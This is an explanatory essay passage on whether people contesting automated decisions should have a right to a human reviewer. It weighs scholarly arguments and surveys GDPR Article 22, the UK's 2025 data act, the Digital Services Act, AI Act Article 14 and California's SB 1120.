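One reason for human review is accountability. Others can ask a human decision-maker for reasons, and can discipline or dismiss someone who abuses the role. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a related condition called tracing, which requires a system's behaviour to be traceable to a human who understood it and could influence it. But that human may be the executive who approved the system. Courts can also hold an organisation to account, as Michigan's Supreme Court did when it let claimants sue the state's unemployment agency. Accountability requires someone with control to answer for the results, and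 putting a junior reviewer on every case doesn't achieve that.

A hearing lets people explain themselves to someone they might persuade. It can bring out facts that aren't in the file, and many people value it even when they lose. Green cites research in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair and trustworthy than human ones, and found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. But a language model can read a ten-page statement that a busy moderator would skim. Compared with a person who has 30 seconds, the model may offer a better hearing in every respect except that it isn't human, which is what some people care about most.

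The power to make an exception is the best of the three reasons, and Binns's case for individual justice depends on it. Even if an AI reviewer recommends leniency, somebody has to accept responsibility for departing from the policy.

### Arguments against a right to a human decision

Sunstein's defence of algorithms starts from the failings of human officials. Algorithms remove noise, and because they don't use mental shortcuts, they can avoid some of the biases that distort human judgement. Sunstein accepts that algorithms can also perpetuate discrimination, but thinks well-constructed ones could reduce it.

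In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai argue that human minds and committees are opaque and biased, just as critics say digital systems are. They want public officials to decide case by case whether a digital system would improve on the people who now do the work. On this view, a right to a human decision could leave people with a worse decision. Asylum seekers' chances in Miami depended heavily on which human decided their case.

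In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, another legal scholar, considers whether accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for individual treatment, or harm to others could justify such a right. Huq concludes that none of them supports a general right, and instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court.

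These arguments are persuasive about routine review. Nobody is wronged when software rather than a person classifies their advertisement as spam, as long as the classification is accurate and they can challenge it. The arguments are less persuasive about serious decisions that someone disputes. The bakery's owner can't tell whether an AI reviewer is well calibrated, and even a well-calibrated reviewer will be wrong about some people. She needs somebody who can obtain the login records if the AI made its mistake because it never received them, and who can suspend a rule if applying it correctly had an absurd result.

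This supports a narrower right, for anyone contesting a serious decision that affects them to reach a human reviewer with real authority. That right is compatible with automating the first verdict and with most of what Sunstein and Coglianese want, and it would cost much less than human review of every case.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have approached the question differently in five current or forthcoming rules: Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the UK's 2025 replacement for it, Article 20(6) of the EU's Digital Services Act, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, and a Californian law on health insurance.

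| Rule | Where it requires a person |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In significant decisions, unless an exception applies; then on request |
| UK rules on automated decisions | On request for most significant decisions; usually in the decision itself if it uses sensitive data |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | On complaint |
| AI Act, Article 14 | In supervision of high-risk systems; in routine review for some biometric identification |
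| California's health insurance rule | In routine review, before a denial on medical grounds |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. The person can then obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The ban on a bakery's account might be significant enough, but the removal of one spam post almost certainly wouldn't be.

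The leading judgment is *Case C‑634/21* (2023), from the CJEU, the EU's highest court. A lender refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that its clients made the decisions. The court held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

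The judgment concerned two separate companies, and it didn't decide when a moderator's approval makes a platform's own automated decision a human one. Its reasoning still counts against nominal review, because the court wanted to stop organisations from avoiding Article 22 by treating an automated result as mere preparation for someone else's decision. European data protection authorities had already warned, in guidance that Green quotes, that oversight must be more than "a token gesture".

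Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed amendments that the campaign group EDRi thinks would weaken it, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft among member states dropped them. The member states agreed their overall position on GDPR reform on 21 October 2026, but it still had to be negotiated with the other EU institutions, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

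The United Kingdom's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the country's version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

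Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify. Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling determined the outcome. The test is easier to pass for the intelligence services. Their process need only give a human the opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, which a reviewer would have even with 30 seconds to decide and a penalty for overrides.

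Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act covers complaints to online platforms about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means, though the first removal can be fully automated. This is close to the Oversight Board's principle that an appeal shouldn't repeat the same automated process, but it is binding law, at least for users in the EU. The wording leaves some doubt about how much a person must do on each complaint, since supervising a decision can mean less than making it.

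*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring and credit scoring but not ordinary spam moderation. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. For certain remote biometric identification systems, two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

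Article 14 isn't yet in force for these systems. Under a July 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030.

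*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises Article 14 for focusing on the companies that provide AI systems and so doing too little to address design and working conditions as causes of automation bias. A provider can warn overseers about this bias, but their employer sets their review quota. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, though it doesn't specify how much time they must have.

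Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has barred health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other qualified health professional must make that judgement after considering the patient's medical history, individual circumstances and the treating clinician's recommendation. The explicit ban doesn't cover approvals, so the law requires human review where a mistake is most likely to harm the patient. A doctor who signs a denial after 30 seconds has probably not considered all the required information, but the patient would need the insurer's records to prove it.
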